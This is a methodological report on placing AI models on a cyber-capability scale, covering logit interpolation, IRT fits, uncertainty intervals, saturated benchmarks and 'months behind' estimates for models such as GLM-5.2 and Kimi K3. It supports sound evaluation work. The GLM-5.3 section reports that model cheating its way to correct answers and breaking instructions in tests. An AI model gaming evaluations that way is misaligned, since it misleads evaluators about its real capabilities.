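Evaluators should split the ladder when the task sets measure different skills. The evidence for a split should include several models from different developers, and the same pattern should appear on new tasks of the same kind. Epoch AI already separates cyber from general capability, and in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch's cyber index to compare open and closed models. A further split between building attacks on software flaws and solving hacking puzzles would need evidence from more than the three models here. Until evaluators have run more models from OpenAI, Google and others, they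 should keep GPT-5.5 on the ladder, report results on the two benchmarks separately and avoid converting scores from one to the other.

### The danger of dropping models until the rest agree

If a designer keeps removing the worst-fitting model, the remaining models' shifts will eventually agree, whether or not the link is good. Suppose eight reference models have shifts that differ from the true value by −0.9, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 logits. The designer removes the models at −0.9 and 0.9, then the one at 0.5.

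| | All eight models | The five that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the shifts | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Apparent link error | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Apparent total error for a new model | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Dropping the reference models that fit poorly makes the link between task sets look more precise, even though it uses less data. A new model can still deviate from the link as much as the dropped models did, so the smaller total error is misleading. The remaining models may also share a developer or a training method, in which case the ladder will fit that family well and mislead evaluators about other models.

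To reduce this risk, designers should decide before seeing the results how large a misfit will trigger an investigation. A reasonable trigger is a shift that differs from the other models' average shift by more than half a logit and more than two standard errors. Designers should remove at most one model that has no documented fault, publish the link with and without it, and still use the original spread to calculate the uncertainty of new placements. If a second such model needs to be removed, the task sets probably measure different skills.

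### Evidence on whether one scale is enough

A single scale predicts benchmark scores well. Ho and colleagues gave each model one capability number and compared the scores it implied with the actual ones. On average, the predictions explained 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. The capability number also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

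The scale was also fairly stable. When Ho and colleagues refitted it 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, the median estimate of annual progress was 0.54 units, almost the same as the original 0.55. This mainly supports using the scale for long-term trends. It is weaker evidence about the gap between two particular models, and provides very little evidence about cyber capabilities, because most scores on Cybench, the hacking benchmark in their data, were clustered near the bottom.

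The remaining variation may not be pure noise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of benchmarks that account for the most variation between models. The first component was general capability, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks, and it captured about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant, but it was interpretable. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". CAISI's cyber data show the same split, although none of the benchmarks with the largest weights on this component tests cyber skills.

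A 2026 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index uses four axes: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a single axis does. But only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have scores, and repeated fits settled on the same axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. The data also include human test-takers, who find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while the reverse is true of many models. Some of the need for extra axes therefore comes from comparing models with people. None of the four axes is specific to cyber.

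Earlier studies also found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found a single factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to explain most of the variation on safety benchmarks, which measure behaviour more than ability.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the question more directly on 53 models. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and fitted the one-parameter model to the rest, first with one ability per AI model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared how well the two versions predicted the hidden results using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.012 for pairs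 of benchmarks that tested the same type of capability, such as reasoning. The gain was 0.032 for safety benchmarks of the same type, and 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they refuse harmless ones.

Evaluators could compare two cyber task sets in a similar way if they had results from a much wider panel of models than the ladder. The published figures may not apply to cyber tasks, because the study included only tasks that a model answers in a single response. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format agreed more closely than benchmarks that tested the same concept. This is another reason for caution when comparing ExploitBench, which counts flags, with CTF-Archive-Diamond, which counts complete solutions.

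### Choosing between one scale and several

A single scale is simple, usually predicts well, and lets users compare two models at a glance. Each additional scale needs its own reference models and enough tasks to measure them, and a ladder of five to eight models can't reliably estimate several abilities at once.

A general scale may hide skills that specific dangers depend on. For example, TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 captured 32% of the flags on ExploitBench but never ran its own code on any of the 41 bugs, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 bugs on average. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such training could have raised Kimi K3's scores on standard benchmarks without teaching it to build complete attacks. It would be worse if a dangerous skill rose while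 the general score stayed flat.

How often this happens depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI suggests that a single underlying ability may drive performance on most tasks, so that a model can hardly become good at hacking without improving elsewhere. Alternatively, developers may improve many separate skills at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but in the second, a general scale would stop predicting dangerous skills as soon as a developer's priorities changed. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as weak evidence for the second explanation.

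Even a scale limited to cyber tasks can hide important differences. Averaged over CAISI's two benchmarks, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by only 0.22 logits. In the main version of Lee and Brumley's test, Mythos Preview used 18 of the 41 bugs to run its own code, while GPT-5.5 used none. With OpenAI's own agent software, GPT-5.5 succeeded on one bug.

Evaluators should summarize each domain with a single scale and publish a model's position on each kind of task beside it. When the positions differ by more than their uncertainty, a developer deciding on safeguards should use the highest one relevant to the threat, since attackers will use a model for what it does best. Because the estimates are noisy, picking the highest will tend to overstate the model's capability, but overstating it is safer than understating it when choosing safeguards.

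## Placing a new model between two reference models

Once the ladder has passed these checks, an evaluator can run a new model on one of the task sets and state its position on the ladder in one of three ways. The more informative ways need more data.

| Method | Data needed | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the nearest reference model | Overall scores for the new model and the ladder on one task set | About as capable as Opus 4.6 |
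| Interpolate in logits | The same scores, with standard errors | 0.54 of the way from GPT-5.4 mini to Opus 4.6 |
| Fit all results jointly with IRT | Task-by-task results for many models, on one or more task sets | 800 points, plus or minus 28 |

### Naming the nearest reference model

AISI used this method when it compared open-weight and closed models in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of its 70 narrow tasks, then matched open-weight models to closed models with about the same average success rate. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both overall and in each of the four difficulty tiers. AISI found the same matches when it ran its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task.

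Naming the reference model closest to a new model gives a result that is easy to understand and to read off a chart, but noise can easily change it. Suppose two reference models are one logit apart and the new model is a third of the way up from the weaker one. With 100 tasks and scores near 50%, the evaluator will name the wrong neighbour about one time in four. On a small task set, "similar to Opus 4.6" may only mean that the test could not separate the new model from Opus 4.6. If the result will decide which safeguards a model needs, the evaluator should name the more capable neighbour unless the new model is clearly below it.

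### Interpolating in logits

To be more precise, the evaluator takes the reference models just below and just above the new model and calculates how far up the gap it lies. With all three scores in logits,

fraction = (new − lower) / (upper − lower)

A fraction of 0 means the new model is level with the lower reference model, and 1 means it is level with the upper one.

This example uses CAISI's results on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of 285 hacking puzzles. GPT-5.4 mini is the lower reference model here because its score is available. The reference models' scores come from CAISI's May 2026 evaluation and GLM-5.2's comes from the July one, but both evaluations used the same type of agent and the same token budget.

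| Model | Score | In logits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32% | −0.75 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | −0.43 |
| Opus 4.6 | 46% | −0.16 |

GLM-5.2 is 0.32 logits above GPT-5.4 mini, and the two reference models are 0.59 logits apart, so GLM-5.2 is 0.54 of the way from the lower reference to the upper one. The fraction is almost the same in percentage points, 0.52, because all three scores are near the middle of the range. The choice of scale matters more when scores are near 0% or 100%. If the reference models scored 90% and 98% and the new model scored 95%, the fraction would be 0.63 in percentage points but only 0.44 in logits.

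A fraction also has no unit, so it is easier to compare across task sets than a distance in logits. If one set separates models more sharply, making every gap 50% larger, the fraction stays the same.

### The uncertainty of the fraction

GLM-5.2's score has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, or 0.12 logits, which is already a fifth of the gap. The reference models' scores are noisy too. With 285 puzzles, their standard errors should be about 0.13 logits for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.12 for Opus 4.6. If f is the fraction and σ stands for each model's standard error, the standard error of the fraction is approximately

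√(σ_new² + (1 − f)²σ_lower² + f²σ_upper²) / (upper − lower)

The formula gives more weight to the nearer reference model, because an error in its score changes the fraction more than an error in the other reference model's score would. Here the result is 0.25.

This approximation slightly understates the uncertainty because it treats the width of the gap as exact. Fieller's method, the standard correction, tests each possible fraction. For a fraction of 0.9, for example, the evaluator finds the point nine tenths of the way up the gap and checks whether the new model is within 1.96 standard errors of it. The 95% interval contains every fraction that passes. For GLM-5.2 it runs from −0.06 to 1.14, so the model could be level with either neighbour.

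That interval is probably too wide, because all three models attempted the same puzzles. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all the similar tasks the benchmark could have included. CAISI's error of 2.9 points is about what 285 randomly chosen puzzles would produce, so it seems to cover the wider set of tasks and include chance variation in which puzzles were chosen. But an unusually hard selection lowers all three scores, and much of that effect cancels when the evaluator compares them. If the models' results on individual puzzles are correlated at 0.5, the interval narrows to between 0.16 and 0.92. An evaluator needs the results for each puzzle to calculate the actual correlation.

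Reference models that are further apart also help. If they were one logit apart with scores near 50%, 285 tasks would be enough to place a model midway between them to within about 0.28 of the gap, even without this correction.

These intervals don't account for how results might change on other kinds of cyber task. If GLM-5.2 did 0.3 logits better or worse than expected on a different task set, its position would shift by half the gap between GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6.

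### Fitting all the results jointly

A joint IRT fit finds the abilities and difficulties that together best predict which models solved which tasks. Models don't all have to attempt the same tasks. Suppose a task set has 100 easy tasks of difficulty −1 and 100 hard ones of difficulty 1. A new model attempts only the easy ones and solves 62. The logit of 62% is 0.49, so the model's estimated ability is −0.51. The one-parameter formula then predicts that it would solve 18% of the hard tasks, or 40% of the whole set.

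CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles and used IRT to estimate a score of 32% for the full set. This estimate is weaker evidence than a complete run because it depends on how well the one-parameter IRT model fits the puzzles.

The May 2026 fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weighted the domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. The scores below have 95% intervals.

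| Model | Capability score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 51 points above GPT-5.4 mini, about a fifth of the 250-point gap between GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on that lead is √(28² + 46²), or 54 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Fieller's method gives an interval of −0.01 to 0.37 for the fraction of the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro is therefore clearly less capable than Opus 4.6 on this scale but may be no better than GPT-5.4 mini.

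The joint score is an average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's position varies widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 0.0 |
| PortBench (software) | 41% | 44% | 60% | 0.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87% | 90% | 91% | 0.7 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 93% | 96% | 95% | 1.7 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 90% | 97% | 92% | 5.2 |

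The fraction is as large as 5.2 partly because the reference models are only 0.25 logits apart on that benchmark. On FrontierScience, another science benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini scored higher than Opus 4.6, so the two can't serve as lower and upper reference models there. A joint fit combines such results into one stable number, but here that number describes general capability, so the evaluator should fit cyber tasks separately for a decision about cyber risk. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2, combining results from ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond with those from two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench.

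A joint fit can also place a model that was tested on only one benchmark, though less precisely. UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 using only its ExploitBench results and gave it a wider uncertainty interval than the other models.

### Independent placements of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Several placements of the same two models are available, most of them by nearest reference model.

| Model | Tests | Nearest reference model | Time between releases |
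|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cyber fit | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall fit | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
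| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's overall fit | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |

CAISI's cyber fit and AISI's narrow tasks agree, which is good evidence that GLM-5.2 is close to Opus 4.6 on short cyber problems, because the two institutes used different tasks. The interpolation on CTF-Archive-Diamond is consistent with this, since it put GLM-5.2 below Opus 4.6 by 0.27 logits, or only 1.6 standard errors.

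GLM-5.2 ranks lower on the long attack simulations. On "The Last Ones", it reached step 7 of 32 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then stalled. If AISI had stopped the test earlier, GLM-5.2 would have looked as capable as Opus 4.6. The token budget can therefore change a model's position on long tasks even when every model gets the same budget.

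Developers tend to place their own models higher than outside evaluators do. Z.ai put GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on PortBench, a private benchmark, the model scored 41.7%, significantly below the 60% that the older Opus 4.6 had scored in May.

### How Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI combines benchmarks

The Cyber-ECI measures cyber capability, and the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on it. Epoch AI built the index from published scores on about fifteen benchmarks, which it gathered from developers' reports, public leaderboards and charts. It combined the scores using a modified version of the method behind its general index. This method gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope, so benchmarks with very different scoring rules can share one scale.

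| Component | What a model must do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking puzzles, with each of the four tiers as a separate benchmark | Find hidden text by breaking into a system | Average success rate per attempt |
| AISI's two cyber ranges | Attack a simulated network | Average share of steps completed |
| CyberGym | Crash programs using 1,507 known flaws | Success rate, with 95% as the maximum |
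| ExploitGym | Run its own code using 898 known flaws | Success rate, with 65% as the maximum |
| OpenAI's hacking puzzles | Solve professional-level challenges | Success in any of 12 attempts |
| SCONE-Bench | Exploit 405 Ethereum smart contracts | Success in any of 8 attempts |
| CTI-REALM | Write rules that detect attacks | Average reward from 0 to 1 |

The lower maximums correct for tasks that no model could pass. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws let an attacker run code, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. If one model succeeds on 200 flaws and another on 450, their raw scores are 22% and 50%. The correction raises these to 34% and 77%, and the gap between the models grows from 1.25 to 1.87 logits. Epoch AI found that the index was not sensitive to the exact maximum, as long as the maximum was at least 50%.

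The correction may be too small for CyberGym. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, partly because its instructions don't make clear that a model must use the flaw it was given. The index also leaves out some relevant results. For example, Epoch AI couldn't use Mythos Preview's result on the range "Cooling Tower" because AISI reported how often the model completed it but not its average number of steps.

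An index like the Cyber-ECI can place a model without new tests, and it depends less on a single task set than interpolation does. But the Cyber-ECI includes AISI's puzzles and ranges, and it shares ExploitBench, Cybench and CVE-Bench with CAISI's cyber fit. Agreement between the index and either institute is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between the two institutes. The index also covers little defensive work, and only through CTI-REALM.

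### Placements of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. It is the top open-weight model on the Cyber-ECI, and Barry reports that it matches the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks on software without human help. The comparison doesn't measure the gap between the two models, and it comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

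Other published results are harder to turn into positions on the ladder. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the AI security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios (23%) at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. This figure isn't directly comparable with the scores Epoch AI lists for CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that Irregular developed, where Opus 4.8 has 16.6% and Mythos Preview has 29.2%. Those scores are the share of all runs that succeeded, while GLM-5.3's result counts a scenario if any run succeeded. GLM-5.3's success rate per run could be much lower than 23%, and the scenarios may not be the same.

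Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). We cannot convert a ratio into a distance on the ladder without knowing the starting score. Doubling a score from 20% to 40% is a gain of 0.98 logits, while going from 40% to 80% is a gain of 1.79.

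Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 rivals the top American models in cybersecurity (Abdullahi, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Z.ai's ExploitBench score for the model is not directly comparable with CAISI's or Epoch AI's, because Z.ai pools the flags the model captured across three rounds, which raises the score.

Evaluators should also read a sample of the model's transcripts before they use its score to place it on the ladder, because a model that gets answers by cheating will appear higher than its skills justify. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 broke instructions in some of Irregular's other tests.

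### Converting a position into "months behind"

Institutes often report that an open-weight model is some number of months behind the frontier. AISI uses this lag to estimate how long defenders have to prepare before today's best cyber capabilities become available without safeguards. There are two main ways to calculate the lag.

AISI matches a new model to the closed model nearest in capability and measures the gap between their release dates. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and its nearest match, Opus 4.6, came out in February, so the gap is four months. This method can only use the release dates of existing models, so a small difference in capability can change the gap by months. If GLM-5.2 had been slightly worse than Opus 4.6, its nearest match might have been Opus 4.5, and the gap would have been seven months.

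The alternative is to draw a trend line through the scores of successive frontier models and find when the line passed the new model's score. CAISI draws straight lines through the scores of frontier models since OpenAI's o1. A straight line smooths out the jumps between releases, but it assumes capability rises at a constant rate.

The frontier's rate of improvement has varied. On CAISI's May 2026 scale, GPT-5 scored roughly 800 in August 2025, Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 in April. The frontier rose by about 33 points a month between the first two releases and by roughly 100 points a month between the last two. A model 100 points behind is three months behind at the slower rate and one month behind at the faster one.

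Epoch AI found that open-weight models released since January 2026 trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its general Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are a similar number of points apart, but they were released eight months apart.

After a large jump in capability, release dates and the trend line can give very different estimates of how far behind a model is. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, about seven months before the Cyber-ECI trend line would have reached its level in November. An open-weight model that matched it in October would be six months behind by release dates but about a month ahead of the trend.

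It is also often unclear which date the months count back from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that today's best open-weight model matches the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from mid-October 2026 gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes the release of Mythos Preview. Counting back from 17 September, when CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3, gives a period before Mythos Preview, when the best closed models were much less capable. The choice of closed models matters too, since Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations at first. CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only publicly released models.

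Readers can also mistake a range of months for a confidence interval. AISI's "4 to 7 months" combines results from two models on two kinds of test. The range doesn't cover all of those results, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on "The Last Ones".

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier also depends on the domain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of four months in general capability, about seven in visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven in cyber. By contrast, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. The evaluators tested different models at different times, so these results don't show whether open-weight models are relatively weak or strong in cyber.

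Finally, the difference in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. At 33 points a month, a six-month lag is about 200 points, so the frontier model has about three times the odds of solving a given task. At 100 points a month, the same lag is 600 points, and the frontier model has more than 30 times the odds. The lag also can't be used to predict when open-weight models will reach today's frontier. AISI warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

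"Months behind" is therefore useful for describing how quickly capabilities spread, but not for deciding whether a model is near a capability threshold.

### Recommended wording for a report

A placement should name the two reference models on either side, the fraction, its interval and the task set. When other task sets give a different position, the report should include those as well. For GLM-5.2, a suitable statement would be:

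On CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hacking puzzles, 1 million weighted tokens per puzzle), GLM-5.2 scores 0.54 of the way from GPT-5.4 mini to Opus 4.6 on a logit scale (95% interval: −0.06 to 1.14). It is level with Opus 4.6 on AISI's 70 narrow cyber tasks and with Opus 4.5 on AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones".

For a placement from a joint fit, the report should say what the scale measures:

On CAISI's general capability scale of May 2026 (16 benchmarks in five domains), DeepSeek V4 Pro is 20% of the way from GPT-5.4 mini to Opus 4.6 (95% interval: −1% to 37%). This scale does not measure cyber capability separately.

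If the interval includes 0 or 1, the evaluator should also report that the test could not distinguish the new model from the reference model at that value. Decisions about safeguards should use the upper end of the interval. The upper end of GLM-5.2's interval is above Opus 4.6, so a developer who treats Opus 4.6 as just below a threshold could not use the puzzle result to show that GLM-5.2 is safely below the threshold.

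If readers want a figure in months, the evaluator can follow the placement with the name of the matching model and both release dates: "GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is level on these tasks with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026." Readers can then work out the lag and update it when a new model appears.

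## When tasks or reference models run out at either end

The placement methods above need one reference model weaker than the new model, one stronger, and tasks that separate them. But the new model may be more capable than every reference model, or the tasks may be so easy that all the strong models score near 100%. The new model ranks at the top in both cases, so evaluators can easily mistake one for the other.

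Suppose an evaluator runs the same three models on two sets of 200 tasks.

| Model | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Second-highest reference model | 88% | 37% |
| Top reference model | 95% | 60% |
| New model | 98% | 80% |

On the easy set, the new model solves only six more tasks than the top reference model, which could be luck. On the hard set, it solves 40 more and still has room to score higher, so these tasks separate the two models well, but no reference model ranks above the new one. The new model's lead in logits is nearly the same on both sets, 0.95 on the easy set and 0.98 on the hard set.

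| | Tasks have run out | Reference models have run out |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | The strongest models all score near the maximum | The reference models are well separated, and the new model is clearly above them but below about 90% |
| Remedy | Harder tasks | A more capable reference model |
| Why the other remedy fails | Another strong model would also score near the maximum | The new model would still be above every rung |

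The same problems occur at the bottom, where every model may score near 0% or a new model may fall below the lowest rung. If that rung is far below any capability threshold, evaluators rarely need a more exact position for a model that clearly falls below it.

In 2026, ExploitBench scores passed the top of the example cyber ladder and then reached the maximum the tasks allow. In July, the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That is about 0.9 logits above CAISI's score for Mythos Preview, the ladder's top model, but the tasks could still measure further gains. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%, so the tasks could no longer measure improvement.

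### Why information disappears near 0% and 100%

When a score p changes slightly, its logit changes by that amount divided by p(1−p). At 50%, p(1−p) is 0.25, so a gain of one percentage point raises the logit by 0.04. At 98%, p(1−p) is 0.0196, so the same gain raises the logit by 0.51, nearly 13 times as much.

Sampling noise also shrinks near the ends, but not fast enough to compensate. With n equally hard tasks, the standard error of a score is √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing by p(1−p) converts it to logits:

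standard error in logits = 1 / √(n × p(1−p))

If a test has n tasks and a model solves each with probability p, statisticians call n × p(1−p) the information in the test. A task that a model solves 98% of the time adds about a thirteenth as much information as one it solves half the time.

| Score | One point, in logits | Standard error with 100 tasks, in points | Standard error with 100 tasks, in logits | Tasks needed for a standard error of 0.2 logits |
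|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.06 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.21 | 2.2 | 0.46 | 526 |
| 98% | 0.51 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 1,276 |

The figures for 2% are the same as for 98%, and so on down the table. Charts of percentages can mislead readers because the error bars get shorter towards 100% while the model's position gets less certain.

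At exactly 0% or 100% the logit is infinite, so the score gives only a bound. If a model solves all n tasks, its true success rate is at least 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. That bound is 74% for ten tasks, 93% for 41 and 97% for 100. Likewise, a model that fails all ten attempts at a cyber range could still have a success rate of up to 26%. Epoch AI replaces scores of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999 before fitting its index, because its statistical model can't fit the exact extremes. The resulting logits of −6.9 and 6.9 are set by convention rather than measured.

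Faulty tasks make the problem worse. As Epoch AI points out, errors in the problem statements can put a benchmark's real maximum below 100%. Suppose a model scores 90% and the real maximum could be either 95% or 92%. The model's rescaled score is 2.89 logits if the maximum is 95% and 3.81 if it is 92%. For a model that scores 50%, the same uncertainty changes the result by only 0.07 logits.

### Epoch AI's rule for including a model

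Epoch AI includes a model in its general index only if at least four of its normalised benchmark scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. At a score of 0.1 or 0.9, a task still gives 36% of the maximum information. Once a model qualifies, the index uses all its scores, including the extreme ones.

Extreme scores are especially uninformative on benchmarks with shallow slopes. At a score of 98%, one percentage point on WeirdML corresponds to 6.4 points on the index, and one on ARC-AGI corresponds to 2.4. At 50%, the figures are 0.5 and 0.2.

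Under this rule, a model that nearly maxes out every benchmark gets no general score until someone runs it on harder ones. This is inconvenient because the newest models attract the most interest, but it is better than publishing a number that depends on a handful of faulty questions. A ladder could use a similar rule and calculate a new model's position only if that model and at least two reference models score between 10% and 90% on the task set.

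### How saturated tests hid Mythos Preview's lead

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The confusion came partly from the two versions of Mythos Preview described earlier and partly from the benchmarks, many of which were close to saturated, according to Epoch AI.

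Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym. If one model scores 95% on Cybench, a model one logit ahead would solve only about one more of the 40 tasks, which is too small a difference to distinguish from luck.

CyberGym has a low ceiling largely because a model passes by crashing a program through a known flaw, which is an early step in building an attack. Lee and Brumley found that publicly available models routinely caused crashes in Chrome's JavaScript engine but almost never managed to run their own code. A benchmark that tests only for a crash gives full marks both to a model that can go no further and to one that can take over the machine.

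ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared soon afterwards, with harder tasks. In Lee and Brumley's main test, Mythos Preview managed to run its own code on 18 bugs and GPT-5.5 on none. That is a lead of at least 1.5 logits after allowing for noise in both counts. The gap in CAISI's partial-credit scores was only 0.67 logits, because those scores also count the early steps that both models usually manage.

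A tie on a saturated test is not evidence that two models are equally capable. Evaluators who matched GPT-5.5 to Mythos Preview on Cybench should have reported that the test could not distinguish them.

In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding software flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, so it had to use evidence from outside the laboratory. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded across 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the rise may partly reflect more searching, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for it. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very capable at finding flaws but that the size of its advance was unclear.

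### The floor in the Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the same 41 ExploitBench bugs. It never managed a full exploit, meaning an attack that runs the attacker's own code. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, so refusals don't explain the failure.

GLM-5.2 also scored zero, so full exploits alone could not separate the two open-weight models. Partial credit could.

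| | Full exploits | Share of flags | Average flags per bug, of 16 | Average step reached in "The Last Ones", of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 20 of 41 | 76.2% | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 41 | 32.2% | 5.2 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 41 | 24.4% | 3.9 | 11 |

Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 0.39 logits on the share of flags. If both models always captured the two flags awarded just for reaching the faulty code, excluding those flags would raise the lead to 0.61 logits. The lead would be weak evidence by itself, because there are only 41 bugs and the flags depend on one another. The models rank in the same order on the cyber range, which makes the lead more convincing.

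Partial credit shows which model gets further, but not how close either is to the final step. GPT-5.5 captured 41% of the flags in CAISI's test, well ahead of Kimi K3, but produced almost no full exploits in Lee and Brumley's. If a capability threshold concerns full exploits, evaluators should report the number of full exploits beside the partial score, with an upper bound on the success rate, which is 7% for zero successes on 41 bugs.

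Evaluators can also deal with a floor by adding easier tasks, giving hints or running more attempts. Running more attempts is the simplest option when a model rarely succeeds, but ten may still be too few. On AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, Mythos Preview succeeded three times and every other model had no successes. This difference could be due to chance, because if Mythos Preview and another model were equally good, all three successes would go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten.

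### Extrapolating above the top reference model

If a new model scores above the top reference model but the tasks still separate models, an evaluator can measure its lead on that task set. Converting the lead to a common scale is riskier, because any error in the reference models' positions has a larger effect the further the new model is above them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, shows how much this can matter. The best score is 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page comparing that model with others. The interpolation formula puts a model at 173 at

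(173 − 130) / (150 − 130) = 2.15

of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Any error in GPT-5's estimate has 2.15 times the effect on this model. If the benchmarks had made GPT-5 look one point less capable than it is, the gap that Epoch AI defines as 20 points should have been 21 of the same units. Correcting the error would shrink the whole scale slightly and lower the top model from 173 to about 171. A one-point error in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimate would move the top model by about 1.2 points. For a model at 140, halfway between the fixed points, either error would matter by only half a point.

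Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so a two-point error corresponds to nearly two months of progress.

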